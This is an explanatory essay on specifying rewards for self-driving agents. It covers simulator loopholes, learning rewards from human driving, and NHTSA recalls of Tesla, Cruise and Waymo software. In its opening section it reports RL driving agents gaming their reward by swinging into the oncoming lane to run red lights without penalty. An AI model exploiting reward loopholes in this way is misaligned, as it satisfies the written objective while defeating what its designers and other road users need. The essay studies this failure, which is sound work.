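The Tartu simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The agent receives a red-light penalty if any part of the car touches the line while it is red. But the line covers only that lane, so a car can run the red light without receiving this penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and driving around the end of the line.

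Sisask and colleagues examined 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16 percent to this reward hacking. This is a failure of specification because the designers wanted cars to stay out of the junction on red but wrote a penalty for touching a line.

They suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would close the gap, but it would also penalise a car that enters on green and may still be in the junction when the light changes. To avoid this, the state has to record the light's colour when the car entered, which takes a single bit of memory like the one that solved the two-barrier problem.

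Most of the other 84 percent occurred because the training reward and CARLA define running a red light differently. These cars had already crossed the line when the light turned red, so the training reward did not penalize them. CARLA counts a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction at that moment.

As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and their penalties in much the same way, yet its agents ran very few red lights. The researchers can't explain why. An agent may never find a loophole in its reward, so a good test score doesn't show that the reward has none.

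### Stop signs without a reason to stop

The Tartu agents often drove through stop signs in CARLA. Their reward did not penalize this because the city map marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line. Yield signs are far more common in Tartu, so the team treated every such line as a yield line.

The team watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62 percent, the agent had nobody to give way to. In 24 percent, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

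The missing penalty is a failure of specification, but the map also causes a small failure of expressiveness, which is simple to fix once someone notices it. If stop signs and yield signs look the same in the state, no reward that depends on this state can require a full stop at one and not the other, so the designer has to label the signs. The state must also record whether the car has already stopped. Otherwise, a car that stopped and then set off gets the same reward as one that rolled slowly through.

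It is unclear whether Gigaflow's reward covered stop signs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention in one place a penalty for running stop signs, but their detailed list of reward terms covers red lights and not stop signs. Sisask and colleagues noticed the conflict and weren't sure which version to copy.

### Rules that nobody rewarded

Some good driving emerged without a specific reward for it. Sisask and colleagues built 128 scenes in which a car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, and in all but one it moved to the correct lane before turning. Its timing was less like a human driver's. It changed lanes only one to three seconds before left turns, but when it had to turn right, it usually moved over almost at once.

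The team also built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed. None of the cars crashed, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, although the yield line was on the side road. When the team hid the lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one scene.

The agents had learned to avoid each other without learning who has priority. The reward has no term for priority, so either car can go first as long as they don't collide. This works among copies of one network, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that pure self-play can lead to effective but "alien" conventions, and they add some human driving data to counter this.

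At crosswalks, the agent stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39 percent of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14 percent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 percent and cut in front in 15 percent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, but a pedestrian might not if the car passes close to them.

The agent's behaviour at yield lines and crosswalks is again mainly a failure of specification, but it is harder to fix than the missing penalty at stop signs. A penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian is fairly easy to write, but Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to compute whether a car yielded. That depends partly on what the other driver would have done if the first car had waited so, like the rule about always being able to stop, it concerns events that never happened.

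### What the simulator specifies

The formula for the reward is short in all these systems, but much of what the designers want is somewhere else.

The rules for ending a run also affect how much an agent loses in a collision. In Tartu, a collision ends the run only if the agent's collision weight is at least 0.5. At 10 m/s, an agent with a weight of exactly 0.5 loses 1 point for the collision itself. If it had four waypoints left, it loses another point because it can no longer reach them. An agent with a weight of 0.49 loses 0.98 points and keeps driving. A small change in the weight therefore roughly doubles the loss from a crash, an effect that can't be seen from the penalty formula alone.

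Wu and colleagues' simulator penalises cars for facing against the direction of the lane, and the map defines that direction. They report that their agents learned, without explicit supervision, to drive on the left where the traffic does. The agents did have to learn how to keep to the correct side, but the map already defined which side that was.

The simulated physics and traffic also affect how an agent learns to drive. The first Tartu agents took bends at impossible speeds until the team limited the tyres' grip. In Gigaflow, up to 5 percent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply for no reason. Without such drivers, the same reward could teach a car to follow too closely, as Skalse and Abate's argument about risky states suggests. The designers chose these percentages, which affect how cautiously the agent drives, much as the weight given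 to collisions in the reward does.

The Gigaflow team also judged which crashes were real and which came from programming errors. Its agents crashed so rarely that these errors accounted for most of the remaining incidents. The team watched videos of the incidents, fixed the errors and retrained the agents, repeating this many times. The simulator had recorded some cars as leaving the road when they crossed a gap less than a millimetre wide between two lanes on the map, so it now ignores gaps of up to 15 cm during training.

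The agents also receive precise information about the road and traffic. *Pictura* (2026) notes that few if any on-board sensors could supply it. A reward that works with this information may not work with cameras, because an agent with uncertain information about what lies ahead has to balance caution against speed much more often.

The benchmark's score also shapes the reward. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan has no penalty for it. When Jaeger and colleagues moved CaRL to nuPlan, they dropped its penalties for red lights and stop signs, partly because the score didn't count them and partly because the recordings were unreliable. An agent that scores 91 on nuPlan was therefore trained without a penalty for running red lights.

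They also had to add a bonus for survival. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early could lose no more points, so the agents drove aggressively. The new reward gives 60 of its 100 points for lasting the full 15 seconds. A car that crashes halfway now gets about 50 points, and a car that stands still gets 60. The change was made to suit the benchmark, but it also corrected a fault in the original reward, which scored the crashed car higher.

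Jaeger and colleagues also trained a version with nuPlan's weights for progress, safety margin, speed and comfort copied into the reward, and doubled the amount of training. The score rose to about 93 in traffic that reacted to the car. But in preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of reward made the driving worse, and they advise against using it in general.

A benchmark can also fail to measure an improvement that its designers care about. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, found that self-play helped little on nuPlan. The report attributes this to the benchmark's background cars, which follow simple rules, so interacting naturally with other drivers doesn't raise the score. Xiaomi still uses self-play to train the version it deploys in the real world.

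## Learning the reward from human drivers

The Tartu team's reward left out stop signs because of a labelling problem in the map, and left out giving way because nobody knew how to compute it. Human drivers handle both without a formula. If a suitable reward exists but is hard to write, a program might be able to infer it from how people drive or from what they say about driving.

### Working backwards from behaviour

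Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, searches for a reward that would explain examples of behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for a policy. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) recommends inverse reinforcement learning for driving, where rewards are hard to write by hand but examples of expert behaviour are plentiful.

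A driver's choice at the junction with three roads can reveal how much weight they give to a collision. The bypass takes a minute longer than the main road and prevents one collision in ten million trips. If a driver who knows this takes the bypass, a collision is at least as bad for them as ten million minutes of delay. If they refuse a one-minute detour elsewhere that would prevent one collision in a billion trips, a collision is no worse for them than a billion minutes of delay. More choices can narrow the range further.

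In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng used this idea to learn different driving styles in a simulated motorway. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes their algorithm, which looks for weights under which the expert scores higher than every agent trained so far, trains a new agent on those weights, and repeats.

A program could also copy drivers directly, without inferring a reward. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why economists often take the extra step of inferring preferences. Denmark has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past sales are a poor guide to what people would buy under a lower tax. A model of what buyers want can still predict those purchases. Similarly, a reward could guide a car in situations that no recorded driver faced.

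The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Mistakes are less serious in choosing a route than in driving, though, because a poor route usually adds only a few minutes to the trip.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same optimal policy. For example, a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, including the expert's.

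### Asking which trip was better

Designers can also show people two trips and ask which they prefer. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use the standard formula for turning such answers into a reward, the Bradley–Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two trips, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

The number β measures how reliably people choose the trip with the higher return. If it is 0, they choose at random.

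Suppose a reward subtracts 1 for each minute and w for each time the car brakes hard, and the designer wants to find w. Trip A takes 25 minutes with no hard braking, so its return is −25. Trip B takes 20 minutes and the car brakes hard three times, so its return is −20 − 3w. Let β be 0.5. If w is 1, trip B's return is −23, and a passenger has a 27 percent chance of preferring A. If w is 3, trip B's return is −29, and the chance is 88 percent. If the designer first thinks these two values are equally likely and then sees one passenger choose A, she should be 77 percent confident that w is 3. If two more passengers choose A, her confidence should rise to 97 percent.

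If 70 percent of a large group choose A, the best-fitting value of w is 2.23. With a β of 1 it would be 1.95, so the estimate depends on how reliable the designer thinks people are. Comparisons between other trips can help estimate β, as long as people are equally reliable in every comparison.

The penalty for a crash is harder to learn this way. Almost everyone will prefer a safe trip of 25 minutes to one that ends in a crash after 20. The formula predicts near-perfect agreement whether the penalty is 100 or 10 million, so the designer couldn't distinguish the two even with a million such comparisons. The designer would have to ask about risks instead, such as whether saving ten minutes is worth a one in a million chance of a crash, but people are bad at judging probabilities that small.

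The formula also cannot represent the gaps in people's preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. A passenger who finds neither trip better must still choose one, and when such choices are split between the two trips, the formula treats the split as evidence that the trips are about equally good.

### Treating a written reward as a clue

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, which treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of the reward the designer intended. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) illustrates the idea with a self-driving car whose designer thought only of clear weather and forgot to specify that the car should slow down on wet roads.

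The method assumes that the designer probably wrote a reward that produces good driving in the test environments:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the driving it produces there)

On dry test streets, a reward that penalises speed in the wet favours the same driving as one that doesn't. The written reward therefore doesn't show which of them is the true one, so a planner that avoids risk will slow down in the rain in case the penalty exists. This works only if the state records that the road is wet. The caution also disappears if the planner averages over the possible rewards, as Ratner and colleagues did in their own experiments.

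Ratner and colleagues tested whether the same idea could make rewards easier to write. Designers usually tune one reward until it works in every test environment, but a change that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. In the experiments, people instead wrote a separate reward for each environment, and a program treated each one as evidence about a single true reward.

Thirty online participants designed rewards for moving around a grid, and 60 others did so for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. They set the weights with sliders. Writing separate rewards took 51.4 percent less time on average and led to 69.8 percent less regret, the true return an agent loses in new environments by following the inferred reward.

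The gains were smaller in follow-up tests in the grid world, where time fell by an average of 25.7 percent and regret by 43.6 percent. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. When every environment contained all five, or only two, the two methods did about equally well. The main study used five environments, and the saving in time was not statistically significant with three, seven or nine.

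These are early results on simple tasks. The participants could see the path that the true reward produced and only had to find weights that reproduced it, but the designer of a car wouldn't have that help. The study therefore tested how well people can turn a known behaviour into numbers, not how well they can decide how a car should behave. Ratner and colleagues suggest self-driving cars as a future application. Their method assumes that one reward suits every environment, but no single reward suits the car that follows another on wet roads and on snow unless the state includes the road surface.

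### The driver who speeds

All these methods assume something about how people's choices relate to what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that drivers choose approximately optimally, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains. But drivers make mistakes, and many drivers make the same ones.

Suppose a driver often does 60 km/h where the limit is 50. They may think the time saved is worth the risk, or they may want to keep to the limit but rarely look at the speedometer. Recordings of their driving could be identical in both cases, yet a taxi that learns from this driver should speed in the first case and slow down in the second.

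Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the person's wishes into behaviour, including all their biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Applied to the speeding driver, their argument allows at least five explanations:

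| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses | What a taxi with the inferred reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| To save time despite the risk | Well | Speed |
| To keep to the limit | Without checking the speedometer | Keep to the limit |
| To do exactly what they do | Well | Copy the driver |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever they want | Anything, since all driving scores the same |
| The opposite of saving time safely | By always picking the worst action | Try to be late and crash |

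Mindermann and Armstrong prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. More recordings can't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. They also use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward that it can't rule out.

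Preferring the simplest explanation would not rule out the absurd one, in which the driver wants to crash and always fails. If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program, the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes little more than two minus signs. The trivial explanations in the third and fourth rows are simpler still. Either can be produced by adding a line or two to a program that predicts the driver's behaviour, and the third is again the reward for copying an ideal driver. A sensible explanation needs extra detail, such as how often the driver forgets to check their speed. Mindermann and Armstrong prove the claims about the absurd and trivial explanations for any reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that the sensible explanation is more complex.

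People can still judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation, such as what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that, given a few of them, the rest could be learned from data.

If the speeding driver slows down on seeing a roadside sign that displays each car's speed, most people would conclude that the speeding was a mistake. That conclusion assumes that better-informed choices are closer to what a person really wants, and that the driver isn't just worried about a speed camera. Both assumptions seem reasonable, but a person has to supply them, so part of the work of specification remains.

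### When the model of the driver is wrong

In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who goes to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk. Similarly, if a driver doesn't slow down for a child hidden behind a van, a program that detects the child and assumes the driver did too may infer that the driver doesn't care about hitting a child.

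Steinhardt and Evans also simulate a woman called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. One model assumes that Alice plans optimally apart from random slips. After six days, it gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task. A second model allows for procrastination and never gives this a high probability.

Long-term plans are also hard to infer from short recordings. Steinhardt and Evans warn that most available data consist of snapshots of many different people. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a common source of human driving data, contains nine-second scenes. Someone who drives slowly for nine seconds might like going slowly or might be looking for a house number.

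Even the right model of a person may not be enough to identify their reward. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people who discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Experiments suggest this weighting describes people better than the usual γ^t.

In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits have a reward of 30. These rewards come one step apart, and k is 1. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 for going home. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A driver might similarly set out intending to rest every two hours and then put off each stop.

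Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount in this way isn't, in general, enough to identify the right policy. This is a case of partial identifiability, where even unlimited data only narrow the reward down to a set. That would be harmless if the rewards in the set differed only in scale, but here they can recommend different behaviour.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

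The designer can narrow down the possible rewards by combining several kinds of evidence, since a mistake that distorts one kind may not affect another. Baur and colleagues combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, in which a supervisor halts the agent, much as a safety driver takes over control of a test car. For each kind of feedback, a formula gives the probability that the person would have acted as they did if a proposed reward were correct. Multiplying these probabilities combines the evidence, so the designer doesn't have to choose how much weight to give a rating relative to a demonstration.

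The different kinds of feedback complemented each other. Demonstrations gave precise information about the reward along the expert's path but very little about other places, while stops showed which places to avoid. In a grid world with a cliff, agents that learned from one kind of feedback scored between 41 and 84 on average, and agents that learned from all four scored 100. A score of 0 represents the performance of random movement, and 100 represents that of an agent trained on the true reward.

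Baur and colleagues then tested the combined method with deliberately wrong assumptions about the feedback. It kept at least 90 percent of its score when the errors affected comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38 to 50 percent when the assumptions overstated how reliably the demonstrators acted. That is worrying for driving, because demonstrations are by far the most plentiful evidence.

A computer program generated all the feedback in these experiments, so the only errors in it were those the researchers had put in. Real people may make the same mistake in more than one kind of feedback. If they underestimate the danger of driving while tired, that error will affect both their driving and their ratings of other people's trips, and combining the two won't correct it.

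### Thirty minutes of human driving

Two recent methods use human driving without separating what drivers want from the mistakes they make. Cornelisse and colleagues start from a reward much shorter than the one used to train the Gigaflow agents. An agent gets +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, so one that stays parked gets 0. This ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes on half its trips and arrives on the other half averages 0, the same as a parked car.

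The human data are 30 minutes of driving, split into 200 nine-second scenes, in which expert drivers controlled Waymo cars by hand. The team first trains a network to predict what these drivers did. It then freezes this network, called the anchor, and trains a new agent by self-play. At every step, training penalises the agent according to how much its probabilities for each action differ from the anchor's, as measured by KL divergence. Training covers about 63 years of simulated driving and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

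For the main test, the agent drove in 10,000 scenes that it had not trained on, while everyone else followed their recorded paths. The team counted a collision as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. The realism score is higher the more closely the driving resembles the recordings.

| Agent | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Realism |
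|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made them less severe. The share of these collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, fell from 23.3 to 2.0 percent. The agents also kept larger gaps, gave way more often and stopped racing to their destinations. But they left the road more often. Using 30 hours of human driving instead of 30 minutes reduced at-fault collisions only slightly further.

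On its own, the anchor reached the destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37 percent of scenes, compared with 97 percent for the final agent. The agent evidently learned to drive competently from the short reward and self-play, while the anchor made its driving habits more human.

*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already combined self-play with a model of human driving. Its method is meant for simulated traffic in which companies can test self-driving software. It uses a much larger anchor, trained on the Waymo dataset, and adds two signals to a reward for reaching the goal safely. The first is the logarithm of the probability that the anchor assigns to the agent's action, and the second is a KL penalty like the one Cornelisse and colleagues use.

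Most of the improvement in realism came from the KL penalty. Realism was 0.70 with the goal and safety reward alone, 0.69 with the logarithmic reward added, and 0.73 with the KL penalty added. It even rose slightly, to 0.74, when Chang and colleagues dropped the reward for reaching the goal.

A simple case suggests why the two signals differ. Suppose 90 percent of drivers brake for an obstacle and 10 percent steer around it. The logarithmic reward is −0.11 for braking and −2.30 for steering, so an agent that maximises it always brakes. The KL penalty preserves the variety of human driving because it is zero only if the agent brakes and steers in the same proportions as the drivers.

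### Does this learn a reward?

SPACeR's logarithmic reward is literally a learned reward, because it comes from human data and gives each action a number. It is a softer version of the reward for copying an ideal driver, and it contributed little. SPACeR's KL penalty is mathematically the same reward plus a bonus for varying the agent's choices. None of these terms shows how many minutes of delay are as bad as one hard brake, or why a driver gave way.

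Both methods therefore mostly avoid writing a reward for considerate driving. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a speeding driver wants to speed, but the agent tends towards speeding whether the driver wants to or not. The written reward can correct a human mistake that leads to collisions in training, but the one used by Cornelisse and colleagues has no term for speed limits. Their use of expert drivers is also a normative assumption, since somebody had to decide whose driving was worth copying.

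### Checking the result

A designer can run Knox and colleagues' checks on an explicit reward that a program has inferred, for example by comparing the returns it assigns to a crash and to a parked car. An agent trained with an anchor has no complete reward to check, so testers have to judge its driving.

Resemblance to human driving is a poor substitute for that judgement. In the table above, the imitation model has the highest realism score but more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the agent with the anchor. Chang and colleagues found that the same benchmark marked down a simulated car for driving safely straight on where the recorded driver had turned into a car park. The benchmark also gave higher scores to agents that left the road where sensor noise made the recorded car appear to do so.

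Collisions with recorded traffic are more informative, but they don't measure safety on real roads. The agent with the anchor causes a collision in 0.7 percent of nine-second scenes, or about once every 21 minutes. This rate overstates the danger, because the recorded cars can't brake or swerve, and some cut in so abruptly that the agent can hardly avoid them. The test also covers only 25 hours, too few to measure the crash rate of a car that goes thousands of hours between collisions. In the 200 scenes where paths crossed most often, the best agents caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question how well these results carry over to real roads.

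A better test of a learned reward would use situations where the competing explanations lead to different predictions. If the town lowers the limit on the speeding driver's street from 50 to 30, a reward for saving time still favours 60, while a reward for keeping to the limit favours 30. A reward that copies the driver gives no guidance until somebody records the driver under the new limit. The test would show which reward the program had learned, but people would still have to decide which one they wanted.

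## Rolling stops, a pullover after a crash, and stopped school buses

Recall reports provide another kind of evidence, from cars on public roads. A company that recalls self-driving software in the United States has to file a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, describing the defect, its cause and the remedy. Tesla, Cruise and Waymo have all filed such reports.

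These events show how hard it is to specify desired driving, but they don't show that a reward function caused any of the failures. None of these companies publishes its full objective, so outsiders can't compare the returns, under the written reward, of what a car did and what people wanted. They can still ask whether the car perceived its situation correctly, whether its rule suited that situation, and whether everyone agreed on what the car should do.

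### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla sent a software update to a small group of drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system. The update let cars roll through some all-way stops, which are junctions where every road has a stop sign. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

- the car's settings allowed rolling stops;
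- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- its speed was below 5.6 mph (9 km/h);
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
- it had sufficient visibility on the approach;
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

If any of these failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Many human drivers do much the same at an empty junction, but Motor Authority points out that this is illegal in most states. NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 cars and disable it. According to the recall report, entering an all-way stop intersection without stopping may make a collision more likely.

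Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla told owners in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* that it had issued the recall proactively.

The cars did what Tesla had designed them to do, and nothing in the recall report suggests that they misread junctions or broke their own rule. Tesla and the regulator therefore disagreed about what people want. Tesla offered the customary rolling stop to people who chose it, and the regulator wanted the full stop that the law requires. Somebody at Tesla had decided when a car could roll through, whereas the simulated cars in Tartu ran stop signs because their reward had no penalty for it.

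Tesla's view has some merit. A car travelling at 9 km/h that responds within half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 1.8 m, so it can stop for almost anyone it detects. But a full stop also protects people the car has not detected yet. Tesla's rule dropped this precaution whenever the car detected nobody, including when it had missed somebody. The legal rule is also much easier to check. A police officer can see whether a car stopped, but not how its software defines "relevant", "near" or "sufficient".

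A reward function could represent either policy. The designer would penalise crossing the line without having stopped, and could waive the penalty when Tesla's seven conditions held. Somebody would still have to decide whether to include the waiver. Knox and colleagues had a different problem with scoring legality, which was not knowing how large the penalties should be.

In February 2023, after the feature was disabled, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the Beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour again included cars that didn't come to a complete stop at junctions.

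### Cruise's pullover

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She was seriously injured but survived. In his published notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise, Dan Luu records that the dragging happened during this second movement.

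Cruise also hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises its findings. Before the first collision, the taxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car. After hitting the pedestrian, it wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over towards the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

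Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The last error can matter because a car already in the outermost lane has no reason to pull over.

People wanted the taxi to stay still while someone might be underneath it. Its rule was to pull over after one kind of collision and stop after another. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. Under this rule, the taxi would have stopped and stayed still if it had classified the impact correctly, so this was mainly an error of perception.

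The rule also made little allowance for such an error. Suppose that moving a car with a person underneath it is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is there is below one in 100,000. Being 99 percent sure that nobody is there is far from enough. A rule based only on the most likely type of collision does not account for this difference in harm.

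The taxi had been tracking a pedestrian moments earlier but had lost track of her. A rule to stay still whenever a nearby pedestrian is unaccounted for would probably have kept it in place, even though it had misclassified the impact. The car would only need to keep a record of the pedestrians it was tracking just before the collision.

On 7 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In a passage that NHTSA quotes, Cruise explains that its cars might try to leave traffic "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". The passage includes one example, a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, but no definition of the full set of situations where pulling over is wrong.

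By then California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges in a statement that one reason was the company's failure to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. The chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise said it was "profoundly remorseful" for the injuries and for breaching the public's trust.

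### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. In autumn 2025, some taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped for school buses and then drove past them.

NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a media report about one such case (Michigan Public, 2025). The taxi, in Georgia, stopped beside the bus. According to NHTSA, it then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm.

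Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such problem until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new version, deployed widely in mid-September, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

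An invented reward shows how a change in prediction can have this effect. Suppose the designer subtracts 20 points for passing a bus with its stop arm out and 1 point for each second spent obstructing a priority vehicle. As long as the car predicts that the bus will stay where it is, waiting carries no penalty. If the car wrongly predicts that the bus is waiting to leave, waiting 30 seconds loses 30 points, while driving past loses only 20. The reward hasn't changed, and a designer who tested it only with the old predictions would never have seen the fault.

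Waymo got both prediction and specification wrong, but the specification error seems more basic. A car that always gave priority to the stop arm would have stayed stopped, whatever it predicted about the bus. Waymo's fix fits this reading, since the new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over "appropriately remaining stationary" for a school bus.

The word "appropriately" leaves some of the specification open. If a fire engine approaches from behind while a car is stopped for a school bus, people want the car to protect the children and let the fire engine through. A rule that always puts one of these first will sometimes be wrong.

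Waymo installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault. It also noted that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people kept working as its cars passed the buses.

This defence addresses only part of what people want. The law requires drivers to wait even if no child steps out from behind the bus, because one might. Like the instruction that a car must always be able to stop, this rule concerns what could happen.

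The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one case a car moved off while a student was crossing the street. An NHTSA official asked Waymo about the district's request in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

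### A wrong answer from Michigan

On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructs the event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved.

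Here the car stopped as people wanted, but a person described the scene incorrectly. Reordering the priorities would not prevent this, because the rule about school buses no longer applies once the car accepts that the signals are off. Waymo could require stronger evidence before a car moves, but it would then have to decide how long a car may hold up traffic when the answer is uncertain, much as Cruise had to decide when a car may pull over.

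In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. This is weak evidence of how often they happened, because only eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the installation, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards.

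Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes this reply and reports that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often Waymo cars pass stopped buses or compare that rate with human drivers'. A recall query also doesn't mean that NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

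Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but even a favourable comparison with human drivers might not satisfy everyone. A company may reasonably want its cars to do better than human drivers, while a school district may want them never to pass a school bus illegally.

### Floods, roadworks and police roadblocks

Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 show how perception and specification can overlap. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo explains that a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross. The car has detected the danger, so the fault lies in its response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones may have given too much priority to avoiding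 other hazards, failed to recognise the zones, or both.

The problem on freeways continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In another case, police were driving slowly across a freeway to hold back traffic, and a Waymo car tried to overtake them on the shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

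In late November Waymo issued two recalls that each appeared to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. For now, Waymo is addressing the first by keeping its cars off freeways. This avoids the situations that the software handles badly, but it doesn't specify what the software should do in them.

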